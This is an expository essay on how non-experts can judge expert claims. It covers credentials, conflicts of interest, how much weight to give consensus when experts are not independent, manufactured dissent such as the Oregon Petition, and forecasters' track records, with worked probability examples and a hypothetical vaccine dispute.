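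A trespasser can come from a much closer field. In 2019 Germany was arguing over whether nitrogen oxides from diesel cars harmed people at levels below the legal limit. Grundmann describes a television debate between Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, and Heinz-Erich Wichmann, an epidemiologist. Both had the title of professor. Köhler was quick and appealed to common sense, arguing that if such small amounts were toxic, regular smokers would die within months. Wichmann argued awkwardly and cited numbers and studies. But Köhler ran a hospital and had never done research on nitrogen oxides, whereas Wichmann was studying their toxic effects. The debate was about how small exposures affect the health of whole populations, which doctors don't learn from treating lungs. Viewers could have found the two men's backgrounds on Wikipedia in a few minutes.

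Elizabeth Anderson's *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) offers a finer scale for such comparisons. Laypeople rank lowest, followed by people with a first degree in science, scientists with doctorates in other fields, and people trained in the field itself. Researchers who regularly publish in the field rank higher, then those whose findings other experts build on, and finally the field's leaders. Anderson ranks outsiders with a relevant skill separately, such as statisticians who assess the field's use of statistics. On a highly technical subject such as climate science, she does not count a doctorate in an unrelated science as expertise.

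The statistician shows why trespassing is not always a fault. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that outsiders have relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer. The philosopher Al Mele, for example, learned enough neuroscience to judge whether its experiments showed that free will is an illusion. Ballantyne objects to holding confident opinions about another field's questions without the competence, but not to investigating them. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, quotes a guideline from Mikkel Gerken that experts should qualify what they say outside their field if listeners are likely to take it for expert testimony. A novice can use this guideline to help judge how much weight to give a claim, for example when a surgeon begins with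 "this isn't my area, but".

### What credentials certify

Most people can't test a cardiologist's knowledge, but they can find out whether a medical school has done so. Goldman counts credentials as appraisals by "meta-experts", people who can judge someone else's expertise. Established authorities certify a trainee once they are satisfied that she has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A credential is therefore no more reliable than the judgement of the people who award it. For example, someone with a genuine diploma in astrology may know everything astrologers think she should, but that doesn't make her predictions reliable.

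This makes it important to find out who granted a title. Time (2025), in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, reports Croce's warning that pseudo-experts may hold formal positions, sometimes in organisations they set up themselves. Better institutions also make mistakes. Fileva mentions people who get their positions through bribes or nepotism, but also the self-taught Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who worked for a time without recognition from any institution. A stranger would have had no good reason to believe in him then. She accepts this as a drawback of the method. It seems tolerable, since self-taught people who claim to have overturned a science are seldom right.

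Credentials also go out of date. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS. Croce calls such people rogue experts and thinks they are more dangerous than outright fakes. One of his cases is Robert Malone, who did early work on mRNA technology but during the pandemic attacked the vaccines on dubious grounds and promoted ivermectin as a cure for Covid. A novice who looked only at Malone's early career would pass him on both this check and the previous one.

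Other marks of recognition also have weaknesses. Researchers often cite a paper because it is controversial or is a convenient survey of a field, so a high citation count doesn't show that they agree with it. Reviewers may accept a paper they find important and well argued even if they don't think its conclusion is true. Grundmann concludes that the only form of reputation that should count for much is other experts' agreement with the particular claim, though we would still need to know who agreed and why. He is probably too hard on certificates, which at least rule out most people who know nothing about a subject.

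### Honesty and accountability

An expert who knows the truth may not tell it. Anderson gives laypeople several warning signs of dishonesty to look for:

- a conflict of interest, such as money from someone with a stake in what people believe
- earlier plagiarism or made-up data
- a history of misleading statements, for instance quoting out of context or picking only favourable data
- persistent misrepresentation of opponents, or false accusations of dishonesty against them

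Anderson then asks whether experts are epistemically responsible, meaning accountable to others who could correct them. It counts against researchers if they avoid peer review, refuse without good reason to share their data, announce findings to the press before showing them to colleagues, or promote crackpot theories on other subjects. Perhaps worst of all is repeating a claim after other experts have refuted it, without answering them. She imagines someone who denies evolution and says that there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, in which the hind limbs shrink and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The denier repeats that there are no transitional fossils. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that he has not replied. If he had said that two of the animals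 were reptiles, he would have addressed the objection, and the listener would need help to check whether he was right.

Anderson's last criterion is agreement among trustworthy experts. She thinks that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can easily apply her criteria to the claim that humans are warming the climate. *Second-order assessment of scientific expert claims and sharing epistemic burdens* disputes this and proposes that experts make themselves easier to assess. Climate change is a favourable case for her criteria because so much about the researchers is public. Someone who wants to know whether a little-known toxicologist has ever misused data may find nothing, and can't tell whether that is because the toxicologist has a clean record or because little about them is public.

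A few of the signs are also ambiguous. During an epidemic, a responsible scientist might have good reason to warn the public before her paper appears. Time reports K. R. Harris's observation that charlatans on social media make a show of courage, independence and open-mindedness, while genuine experts may refuse even to debate a creationist. Records of what people have done, such as a retraction or a finding of misconduct, are harder to fake than the way someone comes across. But they are more useful for ruling people out than for identifying experts because, as Grundmann points out, plenty of honest and impartial people have no expertise.

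### Interests, and the bias nobody declares

Goldman considers an expert's interests one of the easier things for a novice to discover. If two experts disagree, and she has excellent evidence that one is biased and none that the other is, she is justified in trusting the second more unless she has other evidence to consider. The biased expert need not be lying. A witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire has a financial reason to give strong testimony, and may come to sincerely believe whatever helps them get hired again.

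He supports this with a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues examined published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the studies with nonprofit funding, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A reader therefore learns very little from hearing that a company-funded study did not reach an unfavourable conclusion, because 95 percent of them did not. An unfavourable conclusion from a company-funded study would be much more informative.

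The gap could have arisen without money distorting anyone's judgement, because companies may choose to pay for studies of drugs that already look promising, or may leave disappointing results unpublished. A newer and much larger review also found a gap. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined evidence from 75 papers on drugs and medical devices, and found that studies sponsored by the manufacturer were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions than other studies. The usual checks on research methods did not explain the difference, and the sponsored studies did better on one of them, which was whether patients and researchers were kept from knowing who got which treatment. A reader who examined only the methods could therefore easily miss the bias, so it is useful even for an expert to know who paid.

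An expert's stake in a question is only a reason for caution. Time cites the objection that an expert with a stake may still be right, and that someone with no connection to the subject may know less about it. Experts also have interests other than money. Giubilini and colleagues mention careers, visibility and popularity with a particular group, none of which appears in a disclosure statement.

The hardest bias to detect is one that a whole field shares. Nearly every check described so far depends on comparing one expert with others or asking others about her. Members of the field award its degrees, review its papers and sit on its prize committees. If they all lean the same way, a biased expert will have excellent credentials and many colleagues to vouch for her, and no rival will stand out as less biased. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. A field may exclude people with a certain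 point of view and so miss evidence that they would have noticed. Or its members may habitually exaggerate the strength of their findings to outsiders, because they compete with neighbouring fields for money and recognition. He cites Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt despite their credentials.

Critics from outside the field may notice such a bias, but a novice will struggle to tell whether they are right or merely competing for the same grants. Grundmann suggests watching for signs that a science has stopped working properly, such as shutting out dissenters, as happened under Lysenkoism, the Soviet Union's politically imposed biology. This would catch the worst cases. Watson's suggestion is more practical for everyday use. People can come to trust an expert in a field close to the one they are asking about, and use her judgement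 to adjust their own. For example, a family doctor does not compete for psychiatric research funding, but she sees what happens to the patients she refers to psychiatrists.

### How well people judge experts

Coverage of science often makes these checks harder. Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, note that media reports of scientific disagreements can blur the line between experts and non-experts and include people with vested interests. Bromme and Thomm (2016), in *Knowing Who Knows*, found that university students were fairly accurate at judging how relevant experts from various disciplines were to particular science topics, even topics the students knew little about. This is encouraging for the first check, although university students know more than most people about how work is divided among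 the sciences.

People also judge experts by their credentials, especially when they can't follow the argument. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed mock jurors a videotaped trial about whether exposure to a group of industrial chemicals had made a man ill. They varied the strength of his expert witness's credentials and the complexity of the testimony. Stronger credentials made the witness more persuasive when the testimony was complex, but made little difference when it was simple. Relying on credentials is reasonable for jurors who can't assess an argument, since they have little else to go on. But it gives a lawyer with a weak case and a distinguished witness a reason to make the testimony hard to understand.

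Trusting experts involves more than believing they are competent. In the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory, which Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme published in 2015, people rate an expert on 14 pairs of opposite adjectives. The ratings cover three dimensions: expertise (competent or incompetent, for example), integrity (honest or dishonest) and benevolence (considerate or inconsiderate). A patient might think a surgeon is skilled and truthful but still worry that he recommends operations without much concern for what she wants. The inventory measures how trustworthy an expert seems to the raters, so a convincing fraud could score very well.

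### Two speakers on a vaccine

Suppose a father hears two speakers at a public meeting about a new vaccine against a stomach virus. Dr Marsh, a children's surgeon, says the vaccine causes dangerous bowel blockages and that he has operated on three vaccinated babies. Dr Okafor, an epidemiologist, says it causes about one extra blockage for every 50,000 babies vaccinated. Both seem sincere, and Marsh is the better speaker.

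The father first asks what somebody would have to study to settle the matter. Babies sometimes get blockages without any vaccine, so the answer depends on comparing how often they occur in vaccinated and unvaccinated babies, which is a job for epidemiologists. Marsh knows far more than Okafor about treating a blockage, but he sees only the babies who have one. His three cases are a good reason to investigate, but they can't show how common the problem is.

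A search confirms that Okafor has published several recent studies of vaccine side effects and that a university employs her to do this work. Marsh has published no research on the subject, and his medical licence certifies only that he is fit to practise. He is also president of a vaccine safety institute, but the institute is only a website that he registered himself.

When the father looks into their honesty, he finds that Okafor once corrected a published paper after discovering an error in it. An accountable researcher ought to do this, so he shouldn't hold it against her. Marsh has said for two years that the health ministry is hiding its figures on blockages. The ministry published them last spring, and other doctors pointed this out to him, but he still repeats the claim without mentioning the publication.

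Money could bias both Marsh and Okafor. Marsh sells an online course about avoiding vaccines. The vaccine's manufacturer pays for part of Okafor's research, which is a real reason for caution because the company would like her estimate to be low. The father looks for a study without company funding and finds one from a public health agency abroad, which puts the figure at one in 40,000. If Okafor had been the one warning that the vaccine was dangerous, her funding would have made her more believable, because the warning would have gone against the company's interests.

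The father should trust Okafor's estimate over Marsh's warning, but remember that the true figure may be somewhat higher. Neither speaker's training settles whether nurseries should be allowed to turn away unvaccinated children. If Marsh had also been an epidemiologist, with a record as good as Okafor's and no course to sell, the father could not have used these checks to decide whom to believe. He would have had to find out what other epidemiologists thought.

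## Weighing how many experts agree

If Marsh and Okafor had both been well-qualified epidemiologists, the father could have asked how many of their colleagues agreed with each. American courts have used the same idea. Goldman notes that from 1923 to 1993, their governing test for scientific testimony was whether the method behind it had gained "general acceptance" in its field. Judges still consider general acceptance, along with other criteria.

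Agreement is good evidence only if the people who agree came to their view in the right way. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A novice who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more about the truth by hearing it from a thousand followers. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people is no better than hearing it from one if all four repeat the same story.

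### What a second opinion adds

Goldman makes the point precisely with a likelihood ratio, which here is how many times more likely an expert would be to endorse a claim if it were true than if it were false. We multiply our initial odds that the claim is true by this ratio to get our odds after learning of the endorsement.

Suppose the father wants to know whether babies need a second dose of the vaccine. He starts out 50 percent confident that they do, which is odds of 1 to 1. Each expert would say yes 80 percent of the time if babies do need it, and 20 percent of the time if they don't. When the first expert says yes, the father multiplies his odds by 80/20, or 4. His odds are now 4 to 1, which is 80 percent.

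A second expert now says yes too. Because the father already knows the first expert's answer, he has to ask how likely the second was to agree with her if she is right, and how likely if she is wrong. The ratio he needs is:

P(second says yes, given that the first did and the claim is true) ÷ P(second says yes, given that the first did and the claim is false)

| Second expert | Says yes if the claim is true | Says yes if it is false | Ratio | Father's confidence |
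|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies the first | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |
| Echoes the first 40% of the time, true or false | 40% | 40% | 1 | 80% |
| Copies half the time, otherwise judges independently | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Always judges independently | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |

The expert in the second row often disagrees with the first expert, but is no more likely to agree when the first expert is right than when she is wrong, so the agreement is worthless as evidence. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The expert in the fourth row is conditionally independent of the first expert, which means that only the truth links their opinions. They will still agree more often than not, because both are responding to the same facts. Partial independence, as in the third row, is enough for agreement to add some evidence.

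A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Suppose a leader and ten faithful followers tell the father babies need the second dose, while three independent experts tell him they don't. The eleven count as one opinion, worth 4 to 1 in favour. The three are worth 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1 against. Combined, the odds are 16 to 1 against, so he should be about 94 percent confident that the three are right. If he had mistaken the followers for independent experts, he would have put the odds at more than 65,000 to 1 in favour.

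The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices could assume independence until they learn otherwise. Goldman rejects this because people who work in the same field have very often been influenced by the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other. He is more optimistic about scientists who criticise one another's work. A novice can expect some independence among them, and can look for signs that a second expert reached the conclusion by a separate route, such as her own experiment, or started from the first expert's reasons and looked hard for problems with them.

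A second expert's agreement can be stronger evidence when he has critically checked the first expert's work than when he has worked completely separately. If a colleague checks her work and would endorse it 95 percent of the time when she is right but only 15 percent when she is wrong, his agreement raises the father's confidence to 96 percent. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, complains that Goldman's emphasis on independence conflicts with the common view that experts reach better conclusions by deliberating together. The formula allows for this, though the word "independence" is misleading. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, makes a related objection to an attempted proof that agreement is always more reliable in more independent groups. Less independent groups agree more often, but whether the extra agreement is on truths or on falsehoods depends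 on how the members reason, which the mathematics doesn't determine.

### Coady's defence of followers

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, calls Goldman's claim about followers the "non-independence principle" and argues that it is not true in general, because followers may have chosen their leader well. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt's Portuguese overview of the debate, describes his example of a weather forecaster whom sensible people trust because they know her record. These people may be good at judging forecasters even if they are bad at forecasting. Alexandra (2014), reviewing a book in which Coady develops the argument, agrees with him and applies it to climate change. Even if most climate scientists were relying on a few colleagues, they would know which colleagues to rely on, and their acceptance of a claim would still give laypeople a reason to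 believe it.

Followers of this kind add evidence only about whether the first expert is competent. Suppose the father thinks it equally likely that she is right 80 percent of the time and that she is guessing, so her yes makes him only 65 percent sure. He then learns that a colleague has adopted her view without checking it, and that this colleague trusts competent experts 80 percent of the time and guessers 20 percent of the time. The father should now be 80 percent sure that she is competent and 74 percent sure that she is right. More followers would help a little, but no number of them could take him past 80 percent, which is how sure he would be if he knew she was competent. One independent expert known to be right 80 percent of the time would have taken him from 65 to 88 percent.

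Coady is right that a follower's agreement can carry some weight. He also thinks Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption, because a novice's probabilities can change when he learns who trusts whom. But the formula still holds in his example. A colleague who follows only people he has good reason to think competent will agree with the first expert more often when she is right than when she is wrong, which is all Goldman requires. The guru example is misleading because it suggests that anyone who takes an expert's word does so blindly.

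Alexandra is less convinced by Coady's similar defence of rumours. Workplace rumours tend to be accurate, and to get more accurate as they spread, because the people who pass them on care whether they are true and often have relevant knowledge. But false medieval rumours that Jews murdered Christian children also spread widely, among people whose prejudices made the stories seem plausible.

Students could use a test from Zach Barnett, whose work Alves and Posselt also discuss, and ask how confidently they could have predicted the second expert's opinion once they knew the first's. In Alves and Posselt's version of one of his cases, 1,001 specialists test a pizza for gluten with one technique and find some, while a single specialist uses another technique and finds none. Each technique is 95 percent reliable, and everyone uses them correctly. If a technique that gives a wrong result on this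 pizza will do so every time, we can predict the other 1,000 results from the first. The 1,001 results then count as one, and someone who can't eat gluten should treat the two answers as equally likely.

### When a consensus reflects knowledge

Novices seldom have the numbers for these calculations. Miller suggests that they treat a consensus as something to explain, and ask whether shared knowledge is the best explanation. The members might instead have been lucky, or have had a bias in common, or have agreed for some reason unrelated to the truth. He gives three conditions for ruling these out, each of which a consensus can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

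1. Social calibration: the members use the same standards of evidence and the same basic concepts, so that they really are agreeing about the same thing.
2. Apparent consilience of evidence: several different kinds of evidence seem to support the conclusion, and the members are not ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
3. Social diversity: the people who agree differ in their backgrounds and interests.

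Miller illustrates the first condition with the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. Delegates produced a consensus document, but according to one study they did so partly by leaving terms such as "family planning" and "reproductive rights" open to different interpretations. If so, a reader could not infer much from their agreement.

For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 paper seemed to have refuted the theory that bacteria caused them. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies had little reason to support a theory on which one course of antibiotics could replace years of antacids. Supporters of the bacterial theory also had lower standing in the profession. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics, and he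 and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for their work.

People with different biases can still make the same mistake. In the ulcer case, a respected paper, a plausible theory and a commercial interest all favoured the same wrong answer. Miller uses the case to argue that a large and varied group can agree without having knowledge, so he asks about the evidence as well as the people. But a patient in 1970 would have struggled to find out that some researchers had evidence for bacteria. Miller's second condition is the hardest for a novice to check, and she will usually have to rely on experts who review the evidence.

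Miller defends the third condition by imagining a consensus that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. Epidemiologists find no correlation, chemists report that smoke becomes less harmful in open air, and the studies have no obvious flaw in common. Then we learn that tobacco companies helped fund all of them. The evidence still seems to fit together, but the companies' money now explains the agreement better. If researchers with no ties to the industry had also agreed, that explanation would be much weaker.

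Diversity also helps a field find its own mistakes. In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), the historian Naomi Oreskes argues that scientific claims earn trust by surviving criticism from a community of experts, and that a community whose members are all alike may miss assumptions they share. One of her examples is Edward Clarke, a Harvard doctor who argued in 1873 that higher education would damage women's reproductive health. Mary Putnam Jacobi, one of the few women then practising medicine, challenged such claims with evidence from women themselves. Wright similarly wants experts with different skills and perspectives because they can raise a wider range of objections before the group accepts a claim.

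A critic could point out that scientists produced good theories for centuries while excluding most of humanity. Miller replies that some of those theories had weaker support than people thought, and cites the anthropologist Emily Martin, who argued that stereotypes of women as passive led biologists to overlook the egg's active part in fertilisation. This reply is more persuasive for research on the sexes than for research on the melting point of lead. But nobody knows in advance every way scientists' backgrounds might affect their work, and Miller compares diversity to the design of a clinical trial, which has to guard against unknown influences as well as known ones.

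### Finding out what experts think

Someone who wants to know whether experts agree can look for an assessment report, a statement from a scientific academy, a survey of specialists, or a count of what published papers conclude. Each can mislead in a different way, so checking more than one helps.

The best-known assessment reports are those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which review the research on climate change. Such a report is useful because its authors have examined the evidence and each other's reasoning. But they have also read the same studies and worked on a common text, so their agreement should not count as hundreds of independent judgments. They may also have felt some pressure to agree. Wright describes this pressure as a risk for the expert committees that advise the Norwegian and Swedish governments and often present a consensus in their reports.

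In 1956 leading geneticists wrote a consensus report on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences. They disagreed seriously about what level of radiation was safe, but hid this in the report. Miller, following the historian John Beatty, says they did so because they feared that if they looked divided, physicists would claim the subject for themselves, and because they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty. A reader today should be more comfortable with a report whose authors state how confident they are in each conclusion and record any dissent.

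Surveys and counts of papers make it easier to see disagreement. Oreskes's 2004 review of 928 abstracts on climate change found none that rejected the view that humans were causing recent warming, but many took no position, which is weaker evidence of agreement than an explicit endorsement. Researchers can also survey specialists directly, though readers need to know who answered and what they were asked. According to *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), between 97 and 99.9 percent of the peer-reviewed literature supports the view that humans are changing the climate, while 88 percent of surveyed IPCC authors think climate change is a crisis. The second figure is less purely scientific, because whether something is a crisis depends partly on what people value.

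Complete agreement is too strict a standard for consensus. Miller imagines 100 people who are each 95 percent likely to accept a claim. The chance that all of them will accept it is under 1 percent, but more than 90 almost certainly will. He counts the view that HIV causes AIDS as a consensus even though a few scientists reject it.

### Manufactured disagreement

Nearly every consensus has dissenters, so it is easy to make one look weaker than it is. Hawks's *Consilience, convergence, and consensus* discusses an editorial by Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, who worries that the public thinks "scientific consensus" means something like an opinion poll. Thorp cites Kathleen Hall Jamieson's observation that opponents can then discredit a consensus just by finding some scientists who disagree.

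The Oregon Petition took this approach on a large scale. In 1998 the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small private organisation, began asking Americans with science degrees to sign a statement that there was no convincing evidence that greenhouse gases would catastrophically heat the planet. The petition came with a letter from Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, and an article laid out to look like one from the academy's journal. The journal had not published the article, and the academy dissociated itself from the petition. The organisers eventually reported more than 31,000 signatures, about 9,000 of them from people with doctorates.

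Signing required only a bachelor's degree in a suitable subject, and by the organisers' own count only 39 of the signatories were climatologists. The total also leaves out everyone who chose not to sign. Millions of Americans had the necessary degree, so a determined campaign could have collected 31,000 signatures whether the statement was true or false. In Goldman's terms, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Many of the signatories were no doubt sincere, but it was deceptive to present them as evidence that the relevant experts were divided.

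A student who comes across a list like this can ask what share of specialists it represents and how the organisers found the names. Researchers have also tested lessons that warn students about fake experts in advance.

### What happens when people hear about a consensus

The 27-country experiment tested whether telling people how many climate scientists agree about climate change alters what they believe. The researchers divided 10,527 people into three groups. The first read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The second read this and that 88 percent agree it is a crisis. The third, a control group, read neither message.

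Beforehand, participants estimated the scientific agreement at about 85 percent on average, 12 points too low. The gap ranged from about 8 points in the German sample to 21 in the Chinese one. The first message corrected much of this error, raising perceived agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, which would put a typical reader above about 68 percent of the control group. It had far smaller effects on people's own beliefs, at 0.06 standard deviations for believing that the climate is changing and 0.10 for believing that humans are the cause. Worry rose by about 0.05, and the researchers found weak evidence that support for public action did not change. Adding the sentence about a crisis made no further difference to belief in a crisis, worry or support for action.

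Two earlier meta-analyses of mostly US studies found much the same pattern. People learn the figure, and some remember it for days or weeks, but learning it only slightly changes what they think about the climate.

Someone who already thinks that 85 percent of climate scientists agree has most of the reason she needs to believe them, so learning that the figure is 97 percent should not change her mind much. A small change in belief therefore does not necessarily mean that people are refusing to defer. Consistent with this, the message increased belief in climate change more among people who had started with lower estimates of the agreement. Support for a policy such as a carbon tax also depends on views about fairness and cost, which climate scientists cannot settle.

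The researchers found no sign of a backlash. People on the political right and people with less trust in climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others did, probably because they started further from the truth. But the samples were not representative. The researchers recruited participants through social media, 68 percent of participants had a university degree, and only nine were from Lebanon. Participants also saw the message just once. A teacher can reasonably expect students to remember a fact about what experts think, but not to change their opinions on policy because of it.

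### When the field is split

Huemer would have a novice suspend judgement when experts disagree, but she can first learn something from how they split. If 100 experts were each right 80 percent of the time and judged independently, about 80 of them should give the correct answer, and a 60–40 split would be almost impossible. If she sees one, she should conclude that the experts are less reliable on this question than she thought, or that many of them are following each other. Either way, a majority of 60 is much weaker evidence than it first appears.

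Goldman says that when the numbers are fairly close, which side to trust depends on how reliable and independent each side is, and that a novice often won't know this. He does not think she should side with creationists even if they outnumber evolutionary scientists, because he believes creationists depend more on their leaders.

Following the majority can be a mistake even when the experts are equally good and independent. Lahno (2014), in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*, traces the problem to a hidden assumption in Condorcet's jury theorem. Roughly, the theorem states that a majority of competent judges is more likely to be right than any one of them, and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. It assumes that an expert's yes is as trustworthy as her no. But suppose three doctors each test a patient for a disease that is hard to detect. Each doctor will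 find it in 60 percent of people who have it, and will wrongly report it in 5 percent of people who don't. One doctor finds the disease and two do not. If the patient had a 50 percent chance of having the disease before the tests, the chance is now 68 percent, despite the two-to-one vote against. The one positive result outweighs the two negative ones because the doctors often miss the disease but rarely report it in someone who doesn't have it.

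It also helps to look for what both sides accept. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they all use the same mathematics to describe quantum states. Miller would limit the consensus to what they share, and a novice can rely on that without taking a side on the rest. If epidemiologists were evenly divided over whether babies need a second dose of the vaccine, the father could ask whether they agreed that a second dose was safe. If they did, he could have his baby vaccinated again without knowing which side was right.

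## Judging experts by past results and by their arguments

When counting experts does not settle a dispute, a novice can look at how often each side has been right before. Goldman thinks past results may be the best evidence a novice can get. But to check how often an astronomer has been right, a novice needs the correct answers to questions in astronomy, and someone who already knew those answers would hardly need the astronomer.

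Goldman's solution is that a novice who can't answer a question now may easily be able to answer it later. He calls a statement esoteric if only experts can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if a novice can tell too. His example is the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. The statement is esoteric today, but it will become exoteric on that day, when anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it is true. If an astronomer's predictions keep coming true, a novice can infer that she has some way of knowing what will happen, even if he has no idea what it is.

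Repairs allow a similar check. A driver who can't say what is wrong with her car can still tell whether it runs after the mechanic has worked on it. Goldman adds that an expert is unlikely to succeed by luck when a problem has a huge number of possible answers. A doctor chooses from tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to find a series of steps that worked among countless others that would have failed.

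A doctor's past results are hard to judge because people often recover without treatment. Goldman says a novice should check whether the patient recovers faster than untreated patients do, but few patients can make that comparison. Someone whose cold clears up a week after she takes a remedy has learned almost nothing about whether the remedy works.

Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally find out an expert's track record. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to investigate the witnesses. But a few experts with proven records can vouch for many others by training them or judging their work. A credential is therefore better evidence of expertise if it can be traced back to people whose results somebody has checked.

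### Luck and easy questions

Suppose a financial adviser made ten yes/no predictions and got eight right. This is weaker evidence of skill than it sounds. Someone who guessed by flipping a coin would do at least that well 5.5 percent of the time, so among 100 advisers who were all guessing, we should expect five or six to have a record this good, and they are the ones who will advertise it.

A guesser has a 5.5 percent chance of getting at least eight out of ten predictions right, but the chance that an adviser with that record is guessing also depends on how common skill is. Suppose there are 100 guessers and ten skilled advisers who are each right 80 percent of the time. About seven of the skilled advisers and five or six of the guessers will get at least eight out of ten, so a client who picks one of them has only a 55 percent chance of getting a skilled adviser. If she waits for 20 predictions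 and picks someone with at least 16 right, her chance rises to about 91 percent, because guessers are much less likely to reach the same success rate over 20 predictions than over ten.

The difficulty of the questions matters too. If recessions begin in one year out of ten, an adviser who always predicts that none will begin will be right 90 percent of the time without knowing any economics. His record should be compared with what a simple rule would have scored. Conversely, Huang points out in *Track Records* that a top scientist may choose only extremely difficult questions and so have a worse record than less able colleagues.

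### Scoring a forecaster's confidence

Many forecasters give probabilities, and the Brier score takes these into account, unlike a count of right and wrong answers. For each forecast, we take the probability the forecaster gave an event, subtract 1 if it happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

Here is how three forecasters would score if each made ten forecasts and the event happened seven times:

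| Probability given every time | Score when it happens (7 times) | Score when it doesn't (3 times) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who always says 90 percent does no better than the one who always says 50 percent, which favors neither outcome. The first forecaster was right to think the event more likely than not, but her three misses cancelled out what she gained from her seven successes. The forecaster who says 70 percent is well calibrated, meaning that his confidence matches how often he is right.

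Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, someone who forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21, but nobody could use her forecasts to decide when to carry an umbrella. Suppose a second forecaster says 60 percent on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. On the other 60 days he says 10 percent, and it rains on six. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his score is better, at 0.15, because he can tell wetter days from drier ones.

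### When everyone follows the best record

Huang used a computer simulation to test whether track records would help even if everyone could see them. In her model, scientists try to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin once per round. Their beliefs imply a prediction for the next toss, and everyone can see how accurate these predictions have been. The scientists differ in how well they reason from the evidence, how much weight they give to others' opinions and how many people they listen to, but they always listen to those with the best records. Huang compared them with scientists who ranked one another in the same way but formed their beliefs only from their own tosses.

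Listening to the best performers made the scientists less accurate on average, and it made a scientist's standing in the community a much poorer guide to their accuracy. In the early rounds, some scientists have good records by luck, and others adopt their opinions, including the mistaken ones. By the time the records are long enough to be informative, everybody believes much the same thing, so the records barely differ.

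The scientists became much more accurate if they waited 50 rounds before listening to anyone. It helped only a little if half of them chose at random whom to listen to, because that half sometimes listened to people who were usually wrong. Huang doubts that either remedy is easy to apply. Results can take years to arrive, and each scientist has a reason to follow whoever has the best record, even if the community would benefit if some did not.

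Her result depends on the details of the model. In a similar model by Bruner and Holman, communities did well. Their scientists learned slowly whom to consult and saw results only from people they had consulted. Huang's model is also about scientists who gather their own evidence, not novices. A parent who picks a surgeon by her results does not change what other surgeons believe, so Huang's result is less worrying for the parent. It is more worrying for someone who relies on a scientist's fame, since the fame may have started with a few lucky results that other scientists then built on. Neither of them should put much trust in a short record.

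### Where experts outperform other people

Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic forecasts is the best-known test of experts' records. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions on topics such as inflation, elections and war in Korea. The average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing. A simple rule that predicted more of the same did slightly better than the average expert, and statistical models did better than all the experts.

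In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book in which Tetlock reported these results, Collins explains that forecasters usually divided their confidence among three possible outcomes. Experts did no better with more years of experience or on questions in their own specialty. But Collins also points out that Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts, a result that people who quote the study tend to leave out. A student who reads about Tetlock and decides to trust her own political forecasts has therefore drawn the wrong conclusion. She would do better to find out how often similar events have happened and predict the usual outcome.

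The comparison with guessing may also be unfair to the experts. According to Collins, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that the questions were hard and that the answer choices already left out absurd options, so experts got no credit for knowing, for example, that an economy would not grow by a million percent. In *Tackling Tetlock*, Caplan admires the study but keeps his confidence in experts. His objection does not explain why they did worse than the rule that predicted more of the same, since the rule faced the same questions.

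Tetlock called his less accurate experts hedgehogs, because they applied one big idea to everything, and his more accurate experts foxes, because they drew on many sources and were less sure of themselves. Hedgehogs tended to say "moreover" when they explained a forecast, while foxes tended to say "however". A novice can listen for this, although the foxes' advantage was modest and anybody can learn to say "however". The experts a novice is most likely to hear may also be among the worst. In *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand quotes Tetlock's finding that experts in demand were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues.

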